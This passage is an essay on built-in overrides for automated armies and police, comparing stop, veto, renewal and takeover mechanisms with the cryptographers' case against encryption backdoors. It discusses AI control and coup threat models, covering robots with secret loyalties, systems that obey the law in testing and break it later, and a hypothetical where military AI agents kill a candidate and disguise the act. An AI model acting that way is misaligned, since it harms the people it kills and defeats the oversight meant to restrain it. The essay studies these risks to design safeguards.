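# Built-in overrides for automated armies and police, and the lessons of the encryption backdoor debate

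## What a built-in override is

A built-in override for an automated army or police force is a mechanism that designers deliberately include so that someone outside the normal chain of command can stop the machines or change what they do. The holder might be a court, a legislature or some other body that does not answer to the ruler. A ruler needs human soldiers and police officers to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. The override is meant to restore some of this dependence on other people, which the ruler would lose if machines replaced them.

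The main objection to built-in overrides comes from computer security. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have argued against exceptional access, a mechanism that lets an authorised outsider, usually the police with a warrant, read encrypted data. They hold that nobody can restrict such a mechanism to its rightful users. If they are right about messages, they may also be right about armed machines, where a mechanism in the wrong hands could do far more harm. But overrides differ a great deal in what they let their holders do, so the objection may not apply equally to all of them.

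### Automated forces

An automated force is an army or police force in which machines carry out most orders to use or threaten force. People still give the orders and repair the machines, but the force no longer has the large number of soldiers or constables who used to carry out those orders, any of whom might have refused.

This definition avoids the word "autonomous", whose meaning is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" are. The United States has described lethal autonomous weapons to the United Nations as systems that find, choose and attack targets without further operator input. Critics reply that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, according to Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation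 to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They add that a single attack drone may switch between having a person authorise the strike and having software carry it out. For the worry about rulers, the number of people who have to cooperate is a more useful measure. A robot driven remotely depends on a driver who can refuse, whereas a thousand machines sent out by one officer with a single command depend only on that officer, even if none of them picks its own targets.

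No country had an automated force by late 2026, though armies were moving towards one faster than police were. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and the vast majority were simple supply runs (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Some robots also fought. Hanzha (2026), in *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів*, cited a report in the German newspaper Bild that robots attacked Russian positions near Lyman in late October with no infantry beside them. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days (Lowy Institute, *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*). One Ukrainian corps wanted robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year, but its operators still steered them by hand, and the robots could not clear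 a trench or a building as infantry can (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*). The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (DefenseScoop, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needed legislation, and a Pentagon memo gave 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

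Police forces had automated less than armies. China had nearly 50 traffic robots in about eight cities by their manufacturer's count, but they had no guns and no power of arrest, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). In the United States, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, held the federal waivers they needed to automate drone flights by February 2026, according to the digital-rights group EFF. That figure counts waivers, not active programmes. Police in Dallas had already killed a sniper with a robot in 2016, using it to set off explosives during a standoff, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

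### Four kinds of override

An imaginary police force helps show how overrides differ. Suppose a country has replaced its street police with 20,000 patrol machines that can detain people and use force. An interior minister commands them. The supreme court can halt them but has no other control over them. This kind of override is a stop, and the court is its key holder, meaning the person or body able to use it. The legislature could have given the court a different kind of override.

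| Kind of override | What the court could do | What happens if the court does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the machines | The machines go on obeying the minister |
| Order veto | Block a particular order before it takes effect | The order goes ahead |
| Renewal | Renew its consent by a set date, or let the consent lapse | The machines stop on that date |
| Takeover | Give the machines new orders | The machines go on obeying the minister |

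The right-hand column matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the minister has lost an election, intends to stay, and arrests the judges overnight. If the court held a stop, an order veto or a takeover and had not yet used it, the minister still controls the machines in the morning. If the court held a monthly renewal, the machines halt at the end of the month unless someone forces the judges to consent. But a flood at the courthouse, or a clerk who forgets the date, would also leave the country without police. That would be a false stop, which means that the machines halt without good cause or that someone with no right to halt them does so. A failed stop is a rightful attempt to halt the machines that does not work. Renewal makes failed stops less likely but false stops more likely.

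Unlike the other kinds of override, an order veto requires that the court see each order and have time to block it before it takes effect. A court can review a minister's plan to clear a public square next Tuesday, but a patrol machine facing a gunman can't wait an hour for a ruling. An order veto therefore suits large planned operations, and a legislature would have to decide which orders count as large. The legislature could also require the court's approval for each of these orders, rather than just allow a veto. The court's silence would then block the order, and the override would work like a renewal for one order at a time.

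Takeover is the most powerful kind of override, because anyone who gets the court's key can command a police force. A thief with the key to a stop can only halt 20,000 machines. That could be a disaster for the country, but the thief could not use them against anyone.

Stopping and steering are harder to separate than the table suggests. If the court can choose which machines to halt, it can crudely direct the police force. For example, it could halt the 300 around the parliament building while a mob approaches and leave the rest running. A stop that halts all the machines together doesn't let its holder choose among them.

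### What does not count as an override

Every override deliberately makes a system exploitable. On the right signal, the system obeys an outsider against the wishes of the person commanding it. To an interior minister, a lawful halt by the supreme court and a successful hack look much alike, because in both cases a message arrives from elsewhere and the patrol machines stop following the minister's orders. The difference is that the court has a right to send the message and engineers built the machines to accept it.

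An accidental flaw may also let outsiders in, but nobody chose it or decided who should use it, and engineers normally remove it once they find it. A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, often hidden from the system's users. The court's stop need not be a backdoor, because the minister can know about it, the legislature can publish the rules for its use, and the machines can check the court's message as strictly as they check the minister's. People in the encryption debate often use "backdoor" more loosely, for open mechanisms as well as secret ones, which is one reason to distinguish it from "override".

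An operator's emergency stop button is built in on purpose, like an override, but it belongs to the people running the machine. The minister's staff would press it if a patrol machine drove into a crowd by mistake. They are much less likely to press it if the minister sent the machine there deliberately, and the minister can replace anyone who might. AsiaOne describes a central platform from which Chinese police monitor and dispatch their traffic robots. That platform also gives control to the force that already commands the machines.

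A legal rule with no mechanism behind it fails to qualify as an override for a different reason. A statute might forbid the minister to send machines against a peaceful demonstration without a judge's permission. If nothing in the machines checks for that permission, the statute depends on people respecting it, and the minister's order still reaches the machines. Developers could instead train the machines to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them. This approach, called law-following AI, puts a check inside the machine but gives no outsider control over the machine, so it is not an override either.

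### Three hard cases

If the defence ministry held the switch instead of the supreme court, the interior minister could neither use it nor prevent its use, so it would be an override against the interior minister. But both ministries answer to the same head of government, for whom the switch would be another way of giving orders. "Outside the chain of command" therefore means outside a particular person's command. Since the worry is about rulers, an override must be outside the head of government's command, and a switch in the defence ministry fails that test. A switch held by a court whose judges the ruler can dismiss at will comes close to failing it too.

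A manufacturer's update service can be a built-in override, because whoever can install new software on a patrol machine can make it halt, ignore the minister or obey someone else. If the manufacturer can send updates to all 20,000 machines without the ministry's approval, it holds a takeover, whatever the contract calls the service. The engineers meant the update channel for repairs, but it still counts as built-in because they created it deliberately and it lets an outsider change what the machines do. If ministry staff must approve every update, the manufacturer has no override in the strict sense, though it might still get a hidden change past them. A country could therefore have a takeover in its police force before its parliament had debated any override, so the keys that authorise software updates deserve as much attention as the key to the stop.

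The oddest case is a secret flaw known only to parliament. If researchers working for a parliamentary committee find that a malformed radio message shuts down the patrol machines, and the committee tells no one, parliament can halt the force against the minister's wishes, just as it could with a built-in stop. But this is still a flaw, because nobody built it in. Anyone else who discovers the message can use it too. The ministry's engineers may fix the fault in the next update without knowing that they have removed parliament's power to halt the machines. A minister who is unaware of the flaw also has no reason to behave better because of it. If the committee had asked the manufacturer to plant the fault, it would be both an override and a hidden backdoor.

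### Keys, signatures and authentic orders

The patrol machines receive their orders by radio, and anyone with a transmitter can send them a message. So before a machine acts on a message, its software uses keys to check where the message came from.

A secret key is a long random number that its owner keeps private. A common length is 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 keys, far too many for anyone to find the right one by trying them. Keys are used mainly for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for digital signatures, which leave the message readable and show which key the sender used. The debate over exceptional access is mostly about encryption, whereas control over machines depends mostly on signatures.

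Signing takes a pair of mathematically linked keys. The court keeps the secret key, and the factory stores the public key in every patrol machine. To sign an order, the court's computer combines the text of the order with the secret key to produce another number, the signature. A machine that receives the order runs a calculation on the text, the signature and the public key. The calculation succeeds only if someone with the secret key signed exactly that text, so it fails if even one character has been changed.

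As long as the mathematics of the scheme is sound, the public key doesn't help anyone produce signatures. A criminal who steals a patrol machine and takes it apart will find the court's public key inside, but can use it only to check signatures. If all 20,000 machines shared a password for the stop instead, the thief could halt the other 19,999.

A careful check also rejects orders that have expired or that the machine has already received, because someone could record a genuine stop message and broadcast it again months later. Each order therefore carries a serial number and an expiry time. The software must also check that the key is allowed to authorise that type of order. The minister's key authorises patrols and arrests, and the court's key authorises a halt. A table stores these permissions. An engineer who changed the court's entry from "halt" to "any order" would give the court the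 power to command the force as well as stop it, and one who replaced the court's public key with a different key would lock the court out. Neither the table nor the public key needs to be secret, but both need protection against tampering.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the key, not who used it or whether they were forced to. The machines would halt just the same if a thief had copied the court's key, or if soldiers had forced a judge to use it. The court can make both harder by using a threshold scheme, which splits the key among several judges so that, for example, any five of nine must act together to use it.

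Signatures also don't help if the message never arrives. Hanzha reported that the radio link is a weak point of Ukraine's ground robots because the enemy can jam it, and the patrol machines would have the same weakness. Jamming would block the court's stop order, and the machines would keep carrying out the minister's last orders. If the machines instead needed regular renewal from the court to keep running, jamming would block the court's consent, and they would halt even though the judges wanted them to run.

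## The argument for an override outside the ruler's control

An override costs money, can halt a police force by accident and gives an outsider a way into armed machines. The argument for accepting these costs has six premises:

1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of many armed people.
2. Some of those people refuse unlawful orders.
3. Machines that obey one commander remove that check.
4. A law with no mechanism behind it does not bind such machines.
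5. An override held outside the ruler's command would restore a check.
6. No other safeguard does the job as well.

The argument fails if any of the six premises is false. For example, if soldiers always obeyed orders, automation would remove no check on the ruler worth restoring, and if another safeguard worked as well with less danger, nobody should build an override.

### Rulers have needed many armed people

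A president who wants to shut down a parliament needs people to guard the doors and arrest members who come anyway. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply the same reasoning in *Law-Following AI* (2025) to an elected leader who hopes to become a dictator. They add that ordinary workers can also resist, which makes a captured economy less valuable to the ruler.

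A coup doesn't always need many active participants. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as they could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion is usually several hundred soldiers, so the active participants may number only a couple of thousand. But a much larger number of soldiers must cooperate by staying in their barracks.

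A more basic doubt is whether a ruler needs armed force at all. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, thinks the army no longer holds the only tools of mass coercion, because cyberattacks, AI, disinformation and the manipulation of financial markets can also threaten democratic institutions. Scholars of civil-military relations have mostly assumed otherwise. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives the example of a president who uses AI to detect every breach of every law and act on all of them. Such a president might ruin opponents without sending soldiers, and an override on armed machines would not prevent this. A ruler would still need force on the spot to empty a building or hold a city against a crowd, and an override could help in those cases.

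### Some of them refuse

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television and accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activities. The army's chief of staff, acting as martial law commander, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. So the outcome depended on whether at least 151 of the 300 members could reach the chamber and vote before the soldiers stopped them.

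Hesitation repeatedly delayed the operation. An officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul withheld clearance from the helicopters because nobody would explain their mission, which delayed them by roughly 40 minutes. Meanwhile, Assembly members climbed the fence, and their staff piled furniture against the doors. Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building but did not force their way into the chamber. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the members out, and that he had chosen not to. Yoon denied giving that order. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the Capital Defence Command, testified that his own commander had also told him to remove the members, and that he had told the troops behind him not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted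 to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Soldiers still flew to the Assembly and broke in, but many of them then did their job slowly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Confusion also helped, since many soldiers set out without knowing their mission.

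Troops have also obeyed orders to crush protests. In May 1980, paratroopers from the same Special Warfare Command did so in the South Korean city of Gwangju, where the army killed about 165 civilians by the official count. One officer's refusal achieves little if the ruler can find someone else to give the order. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the demonstrators in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the 38th went in under other officers.

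Rulers can also choose officers who are less likely to refuse orders. Brooks reports that within two months of returning to office in 2025, President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and replaced them with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether an order is legal, so their independence is important. Choosing the people at the top may not be enough, though. Yoon had a loyal defence minister but still met resistance from some colonels.

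Officers can check a ruler by refusing orders, but nobody can count on them to do so. This uncertainty is part of the check's value, because a ruler planning a coup can't know in advance which officers will refuse.

### Machines that obey one commander would remove the check

If Yoon had commanded robots that night, nobody would have delayed the helicopters to ask what they were for, and no colonel would have stopped the reinforcements at the bridge. The order to clear the chamber would have gone straight to the machines, quite possibly before 151 members had arrived.

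O'Keefe and colleagues tell a similar story about a fictional American president in 2032. The president is behind in the polls and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents look up the candidate's travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make it look like the work of foreign hackers. A human soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey, but the order never reaches a person who might do so.

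People refuse orders for several reasons, including conscience, concern for their reputation and fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principal and have no such reasons of their own. A henchman follows the law only as far as this keeps its principal out of trouble. Automation would also remove the slowness of large organisations. Rozenshtein, a former US Justice Department lawyer, recalls that civil servants can delay a directive, misread it or not know what the president wants. This friction is usually a nuisance, but Rozenshtein suggests that it may also protect a country from tyranny.

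This premise holds only if the machines are built to obey one commander, and Forethought expects pressure to make military systems follow the law as well as their leaders. It gives three reasons why this pressure might fail. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can cite that role when demanding obedience. Today's military systems are designed to follow instructions and leave questions of legality to their human operators, and officials may be reluctant to let machines judge what is legal. A government could also rush a system into service during a war scare, before anyone has decided what it should do when the president's orders conflict with the law.

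The danger begins before the whole force is automated. If a few battalions can carry out a coup, a few battalions' worth of machines might be enough, provided the human soldiers elsewhere don't intervene.

Forethought describes other ways for one person to gain control of armed machines. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, an attacker could hack the machines, or someone with very advanced AI could build a private robot army in secret. An override might halt secretly loyal machines if the developer had not tampered with it, but a skilled hacker would probably try to disable it first. A secret army would have no override, because its builder would not install one.

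### A law alone would not bind them

Laws against misuse often work by threatening to punish the people who carry out orders. Automation removes those people, so forbidding the ruler to misuse the machines may not be enough.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating the Constitution, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the relevant statute. The staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, so they would not be liable either. If the state were also immune from suit, the prisoner would get nothing.

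Whoever gives the order can still face legal punishment, but may be the hardest person to prosecute. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within the office's exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers unlawful military orders. Even a mistaken belief that it does could embolden a president, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. A president's immunity matters less when human subordinates carry out the orders, because they can still go to prison.

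A court order has the same weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a judge can order an official to keep an AI agent from breaking the law, but unless engineers have designed the agent to follow such orders, it will still break the law whenever it can do so without getting its principal into trouble. The Assembly's vote in Seoul also had no technical means of enforcement. It ended the crisis because the soldiers left and President Yoon eventually complied, whereas robots under his command would have stayed until he ordered them to leave.

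Legislatures may fail to pass suitable laws. Rozenshtein observes that a president can veto limits on presidential power and can ignore or narrowly interpret those that pass. According to Forethought, autonomous weapons in the United States are subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

All this supports a slightly weaker premise than the one in the list. Law can bind machines, but only through people who fear it or through something in the machines. For example, it can require a manufacturer to build a stop into every patrol robot before the police may buy it.

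A president who can veto or ignore a statute can do the same to one that requires an override, which is a problem for supporters of overrides. But once the override is built into the machines, getting rid of it means removing it from thousands of robots, and the engineers given that job may ask why or tell a journalist. Forethought argues more generally that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, so a safeguard that a determined ruler could eventually remove may still prevent most attempts.

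### An override held elsewhere would restore a check

Forethought proposes that a large group of autonomous weapons should act on an order only after several senior people have approved it, with more approvals for bigger changes in strategy. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch under human control for emergencies in which the weapons themselves attempt a coup.

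Forethought argues that the switch should be hard-coded rather than rely on a neural network responding correctly. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can be sure what it will do in a situation unlike those examples. If engineers merely trained robots to halt on a stop order, a robot with a hidden loyalty might learn to halt in tests but carry on during a coup. A hard-coded switch avoids this by bypassing the network, for instance by cutting power to the motors regardless of the network's output.

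These proposals are incomplete, and only the court veto clearly puts power outside the ruler's control. Approval by several generals is not an override if the president can dismiss them all. Forethought suggests its off-switch mainly as a defence against secret loyalties and does not say who would hold it. If the president held it, the switch would protect him or her from a treacherous manufacturer but leave the country unprotected from presidential abuse.

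Suppose again that Yoon had robots in Seoul, and that the speaker of the Assembly had the power to shut them down. The speaker could have stopped them all soon after the broadcast, without waiting for a vote. But if some robots had already been near the speaker's home, they might have reached the speaker first. A monthly renewal requirement would have made no difference unless a renewal happened to be due that night. Requiring a court's approval before any large deployment near the Assembly would have worked best, because the robots would have stayed where they were until the court approved.

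The soldiers' slowness gave the Assembly time to act. A stop adds no such delay, so its holder has to recognise the danger, decide and send the signal before the machines arrive, which a legislature or court can rarely do.

In other ways an override could do more than reluctant soldiers. The paratroopers in Gwangju obeyed, but if machines had been sent instead, a court with an override could have halted them. Still, the check an override would restore differs from the one that automation removed. Thousands of people had some chance to obstruct Yoon, and he could not have arrested them all. An override leaves the decision to a few people, who may be miles from the scene and dependent on other people's reports.

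### Armies that needed regular permission

Renewal has a long history in constitutional law. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. In the same year, after soldiers at Ipswich had mutinied, Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish mutiny and desertion, even with death. The act lasted only about seven months, and this power would expire with it unless Parliament passed a new one. Parliament kept passing new acts, usually for a year at a time, until it adopted a different system in 1879.

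The framers of the US Constitution wanted a similar safeguard. As Brooks explains, they saw the military as the main potential threat to the new republic and divided authority over it. The president commands the forces, while Congress declares war, raises the forces and makes rules for them. The Constitution also forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, though it sets no limit for the navy. Alexander Hamilton defended the army limit in the *Federalist* essays, arguing that it would force Congress to debate and vote on the army regularly, in view of the voters.

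Neither arrangement worked like an off-switch. Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse for about three years from 1698, and a small army carried on without it. In 1877 a dispute in Congress over the use of troops in the South left the US Army without pay from July until November. Most soldiers stayed at their posts, and President Hayes sent some of them against striking railway workers that summer.

Whatever threat these arrangements carried depended on people. A soldier might leave if he wasn't paid or if nobody could punish him for deserting, but a robot keeps working until it needs power, ammunition or a spare part. A government that has already bought 20,000 robots may not need much more from the legislature for some time. A legislature that wants to keep its old power over an automated army therefore has to build the expiry date into the machines.

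It also matters who can renew an emergency declaration, because a deadline does little if the ruler can extend it. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could make declarations lapse after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them. The United States now has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and the president can extend each of them every year.

### Whether another safeguard would do as well

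The last premise is the weakest. Each of the main alternatives to an override does something an override cannot, and some would make an override more useful.

Law-following AI is the most ambitious alternative. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in government should refuse illegal orders and also avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually involved translating a few legal rules into computer code. Current AI systems can read the law in ordinary language, so developers could instead train them to follow a broad range of existing law. The government would test each system and deploy it only if it scored well enough. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the tests should check that the system obeys the law even when instructed not to.

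A law-following robot could refuse an order on the spot, without needing a signal that an enemy could jam or a judge whom a ruler could arrest. It could also refuse to commit small abuses, such as a single unlawful arrest. An override is too blunt to stop these, and too slow, because no court would hear about them in time.

But the robot has to know what the law requires. AI's legal skills have improved fast. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its later o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Other problems may be harder to solve. The workshop's participants asked how strictly such a system should obey the law, and whether it should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose. These questions are much harder in a constitutional crisis,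 because each side claims to have the law on its side. South Korea's Constitutional Court took until April to rule on what Yoon had done in December, and a robot outside the Assembly would have had minutes. An order to drag out elected members might have been easy to refuse, but an order to "secure the building" under a martial law declaration would have been harder to judge. Forethought also warns that leaders could use AI to craft legal justifications that such machines would accept.

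The effects of training might also not last. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, undermines the assumption that developers can durably embed legal compliance. A system might obey the law during testing and break it later. A hard-coded stop would still work on that system, and on one that broke the law by mistake.

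One way to settle disputes over the law would be to train the machines to follow the rulings of a committee, such as a supreme court. Forethought considers this but warns that if powerful machines deferred completely to the committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts do not have this power today, because other people can ignore an outrageous judgment. If a supreme court declared that it would now pass the laws and run the government, the army would probably not support it, but machines trained to accept every ruling would. Forethought suggests training them instead to predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

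If automated armies and police defer completely to a committee, that lets the committee take power, even if its members never touch a key. A court that could only stop these forces could paralyse a government it disliked but could not replace it.

Dividing command among many officers would preserve more of the old check. Under one of Forethought's proposals, each lower-ranking officer would control a small group of machines, and generals could reach the machines only through these officers. If the interior minister's 20,000 patrol machines were divided among 400 officers with 50 each, any officer could refuse an order or respond slowly, and the officers would know more about events on the street than a distant judge. But if 1,000 machines were enough to seize the parliament, the minister would need only 20 loyal officers, and might be able to choose them. An override does not depend on the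 loyalty of anyone in the chain of command.

Buying robots from several independent suppliers protects a country from the manufacturers, because if one company had built a secret loyalty into its robots, the others' robots could oppose them. Forethought points out that the suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, since otherwise one developer could corrupt all the robots at once. Having several suppliers doesn't protect against a ruler who openly commands all their robots, which is the case an override is for. Putting the same override in every robot would also weaken the protection that several suppliers provide, because otherwise different machines would share a weak point.

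A ban on domestic use would go further. Forethought tentatively suggests that countries could use fully autonomous weapons only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Only human soldiers would deal with an uprising by citizens. Forethought also mentions geofencing, software that stops a machine from operating outside set boundaries. If the ban worked, nobody would have to notice a coup and press a button in time. But the ruler might describe protesters as foreign agents, and whoever controls the geofence could change its boundaries. A ban also can't apply to police robots, which are meant for use at home. With an override, a country could use police robots and still have a way to halt them.

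The holder of an override key also needs to know what the machines are doing, and logs would help with that. Yoon announced martial law on television, but the president in the story of the campaign bus acted in secret. Forethought wants governments to keep comprehensive records of their use of AI and to have suspicious behaviour reported automatically to a court or a congressional committee. It notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records that other systems can check. But a committee that learns of a coup from an automatic report still needs a way to stop the machines, so logs and an override complement each other.

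Keeping human soldiers and police would preserve the original check, because thousands of people could still refuse orders. It would also need no new keys or untested software. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on banning AI agents from government, but they give some reasons for doubt. A ban would deprive citizens of better services, and governments may need trustworthy AI systems to supervise untrustworthy ones. Foreign competitors might automate anyway, leaving a country that hesitated with little choice but to follow. Armies have a further reason to automate, since no soldier dies when a robot is destroyed. An override would let a country have these benefits and keep some way to restrain its ruler.

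The argument from competition applies much less to police. A country whose neighbours have robot armies may feel it must build one too, but it doesn't compete with other countries to police its own streets. If it fears what a future ruler might do with robot police, it can keep hiring human officers.

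## The cryptographers' argument against exceptional access

Every override depends on a key that somebody has to keep safe. Since 1993 cryptographers have argued that governments cannot safely keep the keys for exceptional access to encrypted data. Their argument counts against every override if it proves that nobody could ever restrict such a mechanism to its rightful users. If it proves only that nobody has done so yet, the details of each mechanism matter much more.

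### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a warrant decrypt them. The plan was a form of key escrow, in which third parties store copies of keys and hand them over on lawful demand. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret. Companies did not have to use it, but the government hoped to make it the normal choice by buying it in bulk.

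At the factory, each chip received a serial number and its own secret key, 80 binary digits long. Two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, served as escrow agents, and each held one part of every chip's key. One agent held a random 80-digit number, and the other held a number that recorded where the key differed from it. For a four-digit key of 1011 and a random number of 0110, the second agent's number would be 1101, with a 1 in each place where the two differ. Anyone with both numbers could compute the key immediately, but an agent with only one would learn nothing about the key, and all 2^80 possibilities, roughly 10^24, would remain equally likely. If each agent had held half of the key's digits, a dishonest agent would have had only the other 40 to guess.

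When two people with Clipper phones began a call, the phones agreed on a session key for that call only. The chip in each phone encrypted a copy of the session key with its own key, added its serial number, and encrypted both with another key that was the same in every chip. It sent the result, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, along with the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call unless it received a valid field. Police tapping the line could remove the outer layer of encryption with the common key and read the serial number. They could then show their legal authority to the two escrow agents, get one part of the chip's key from each, combine the parts to recover the session key, and listen.

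Splitting the key protected it only until its first use. Once the police had combined the parts, they could decrypt every call that phone had ever made or would make, and nothing in the cryptography limited them to the dates on the warrant. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

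### From key escrow to scanning on the phone

American officials then turned to export rules. From the end of 1996, companies could sell somewhat stronger encryption abroad if they promised to build in a way of recovering keys. Eleven cryptographers and security engineers replied in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They included Blaze, Hal Abelson of MIT, and Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key cryptography. The paper examined what it would take to give the police access, leaving aside whether they ought to have it. It pointed out that a business may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee dies, but has no use for a spare key to a phone call, because it can call again. The police wanted keys to both, within hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. Nobody knew how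 to build such a system securely for millions of people.

The demand returned after 2014, when Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that it could not undo itself. Most of the 1997 group and several newcomers answered with a long technical report and a short column. The column, *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann and colleagues, 2015), concluded that a mandate for exceptional access would do even more damage than it would have twenty years earlier. The internet had become far more complex, and its existing insecurity was already causing great economic harm.

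By 2021 the dispute had moved from keys to client-side scanning, which leaves encryption intact but examines data on the phone before they are encrypted. Apple had announced software that would compare photos on a user's phone with a list of known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its servers. Abelson and thirteen colleagues argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that scanning still gives an outsider access to what encryption should protect, and does so on everyone's phone, not just a suspect's. Whoever controls the list decides what the phones search for, and users have no good way to check it. A government could add a banned political poster, for example. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

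### What access does to a secure system

Modern messaging depends on forward secrecy, in which two phones create a new key for each session, or even each message, and delete it right after use. A thief who breaks into a company's server cannot read traffic he recorded earlier, because the keys no longer exist. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep those keys or a master key that recovers them. Neumann and colleagues note that many systems now use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to check that nobody has forged it, so someone with a stored copy might be able to write false messages as well as read real ones.

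This objection is weaker for stored files, because someone who wants to open a photo album next year has to keep its key anyway. An access mechanism still adds a second place where the key could be stolen.

Access also requires more software, and new features can interact with old ones in unforeseen ways. A program with ten features has 45 pairs that might interfere, and an eleventh feature adds ten more. According to Neumann and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of developers worldwide would have to deploy and test the new features. Telephone companies have an easier task, since they tend to use similar technology and are more likely to have the staff to deal with flaws. Even there, state hackers have exploited weaknesses connected with access requirements, and critics now usually cite Athens, Juniper and Salt Typhoon.

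Complexity alone is not a reason to reject a feature, since software updates often add it. But mistakes in an access mechanism are more dangerous than mistakes in most features. A bug in most parts of a messaging app will not expose anyone's conversations, whereas an access mechanism is designed to expose them.

Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. People report many software faults because they notice something odd, but an access mechanism must give suspects no sign that police are using it. If a criminal gang learned to use it, its victims would see no sign either. Neumann and colleagues expect secret use to make security testing less effective. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the design and keeping only the individual uses secret, but governments have often wanted to hide both.

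### Keys worth stealing

A company, the police or a third party has to store the access keys, and anyone who steals them gains the same access. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office, including background checks on people who had applied for security clearances. Neumann and colleagues use this theft to show how much harm follows when many organisations depend on one institution with poor security. They also mention Chinese agents who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets.

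An attacker may be able to use coercion instead of breaking in. Under one 2016 proposal, Apple would have kept a device for decrypting phones that the police had seized. Landau (2016), writing for the same group of cryptographers, replied in *Exceptional Access* that a foreign state could coerce one of the technicians. A government could also force Apple to hand over the device.

Security engineers can protect such a valuable key by keeping it on a computer with no network connection and splitting it among several holders. But Neumann and colleagues argue that both precautions would be impractical because the police want answers quickly. A detective looking for a kidnapped child cannot wait for five officials to travel to a vault, and if police forces sent thousands of requests a year, the vault would have to be open almost all the time.

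This premise depends more than the others on a choice of policy. A government could keep its keys offline and split if it were willing to wait a week and to use its power in only a few hundred cases a year, but police forces have usually asked for more than that.

### Every government will ask

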